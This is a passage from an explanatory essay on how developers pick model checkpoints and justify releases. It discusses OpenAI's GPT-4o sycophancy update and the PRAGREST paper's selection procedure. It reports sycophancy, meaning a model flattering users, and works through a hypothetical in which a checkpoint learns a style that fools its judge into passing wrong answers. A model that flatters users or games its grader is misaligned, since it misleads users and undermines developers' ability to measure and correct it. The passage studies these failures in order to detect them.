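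OpenAI could have followed up on the testers' unease by having staff do a blind comparison of the old and new models' replies in, say, 200 emotionally charged conversations. If staff had preferred the old model in 60% of the conversations, the result would have been 2.8 standard errors from an even split and much harder to dismiss than the unease alone. However, someone would have had to suspect sycophancy already to choose those conversations. Short exchanges might also have missed part of the problem, since OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

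This case differs from measured disagreement with a rubric grader because the testers didn't grade the same answers as an automatic grader, so nobody could calculate the gap between their grades or its margin of error. The reward also combined several signals, and some of the favourable evidence came from real users. An expert is usually a better judge than a rubric grader of whether an answer contains a required warning, but when users enjoy a model that experts distrust, both groups are reporting something real, and the developer has to decide which matters more.

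OpenAI was also comparing a finished update with the model already in use, not choosing between checkpoints of one run. The case is good evidence that experts' overall impressions should be able to delay a release, but it doesn't show how large a gap between grader and expert scores should stop a training run.

### What developers reported in 2026

The evidence developers publish with a release mostly concerns whether the model is good and safe enough to ship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pre-deployment evaluations and reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cites an automated alignment assessment and feedback from early-access customers who ran their own tests. Results like these can justify a release, but they don't show that the model was the best checkpoint available, because an earlier one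 might have passed the same tests and given better answers.

Developers also sometimes release a model with a known fault. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt in its own chat application, and deferred changes in training to future models. OpenAI also first responded to the GPT-4o problem with a new system prompt.

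A prompt can be a sensible way to fix a fault when the fault is specific and the developer knows how the model should behave. Writing one is much quicker than resuming training, and it lets the developer keep a checkpoint that is better in other respects. But a prompt in the developer's own application doesn't protect people who use the model through another company's product. Experts who help choose a checkpoint should therefore grade answers produced with the prompt that will be in place for users, and also without it if the developer sells access to the model itself.

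### Selection rules in research papers

Developers often publish more about how they evaluated the final model than about how they picked it. In its explanation of the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI described the tests on the combined model but not how it chose a checkpoint from the training run. Without the selection rule, readers can't tell whether the reported model was the last checkpoint saved or the best of many.

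*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* is more open about checkpoint selection, giving the training step of the checkpoint behind each main result. In one mathematics comparison, the best new method reached its highest average at step 260 and a baseline reached its highest at step 440, so the methods had different amounts of training. However, the researchers chose the checkpoints using the same benchmarks on which they reported results.

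Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, avoid that overlap. They trained models to understand implied meaning, such as recognizing that someone who mentions a creased shirt may be asking for help with the ironing. The model wrote its own training questions and reference answers, and an untrained copy of it judged whether new answers were correct. The selection procedure had four steps:

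1. Save a checkpoint after every training step.
2. Generate a new set of questions, with 100 for each of six kinds of implied meaning, and remove any that appeared in training.
3. Have each checkpoint answer the questions, and score the answers with the judge used in training.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest score, or the later one if there is a tie.

The questions used to choose the checkpoint were separate from the paper's benchmarks, so a lucky score on them couldn't directly inflate the reported results. The fixed rule also prevented the researchers from choosing a checkpoint after seeing the benchmark scores. But the selection score was the correctness part of the training reward, measured on new questions, so it couldn't show whether the judge was wrong.

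Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model earns more reward even on new examples, but the reward no longer matches what people want. Held-out prompts can therefore detect overfitting, but detecting over-optimization requires a judge other than the one that gave the reward.

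The human labels that Park and colleagues collected show how the selection could go wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers, and the judge agreed with them on 80. The published error rates imply that the judge passed 39 of the 48 answers they considered correct and 11 of the 52 they didn't. The judge's pass rate was therefore only 2 points above theirs, but more than a fifth of the answers it passed were wrong.

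If those error rates stayed the same throughout training, a better checkpoint would still get a higher score on average. But suppose an early checkpoint answers 75% of questions correctly and a later one only 72%, and the later one has learned a style that makes the judge accept 35% of its wrong answers instead of 21%. The judge would give the early checkpoint about 66% and the later one about 68%. The rule would select the worse model, and using more held-out questions would make it do so more consistently.

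Nothing suggests that this happened in practice. The trained models improved on outside benchmarks, gaining an average of more than 5 points over the original models on three of them. The judge could also see a reference answer, which makes some kinds of false credit harder to earn. Still, the researchers had checked the judge before reinforcement learning and used it afterwards to choose the final model. Labelling another 100 answers from the selected checkpoint would most likely have detected a fall in agreement from 80% to 60%, if one had occurred.
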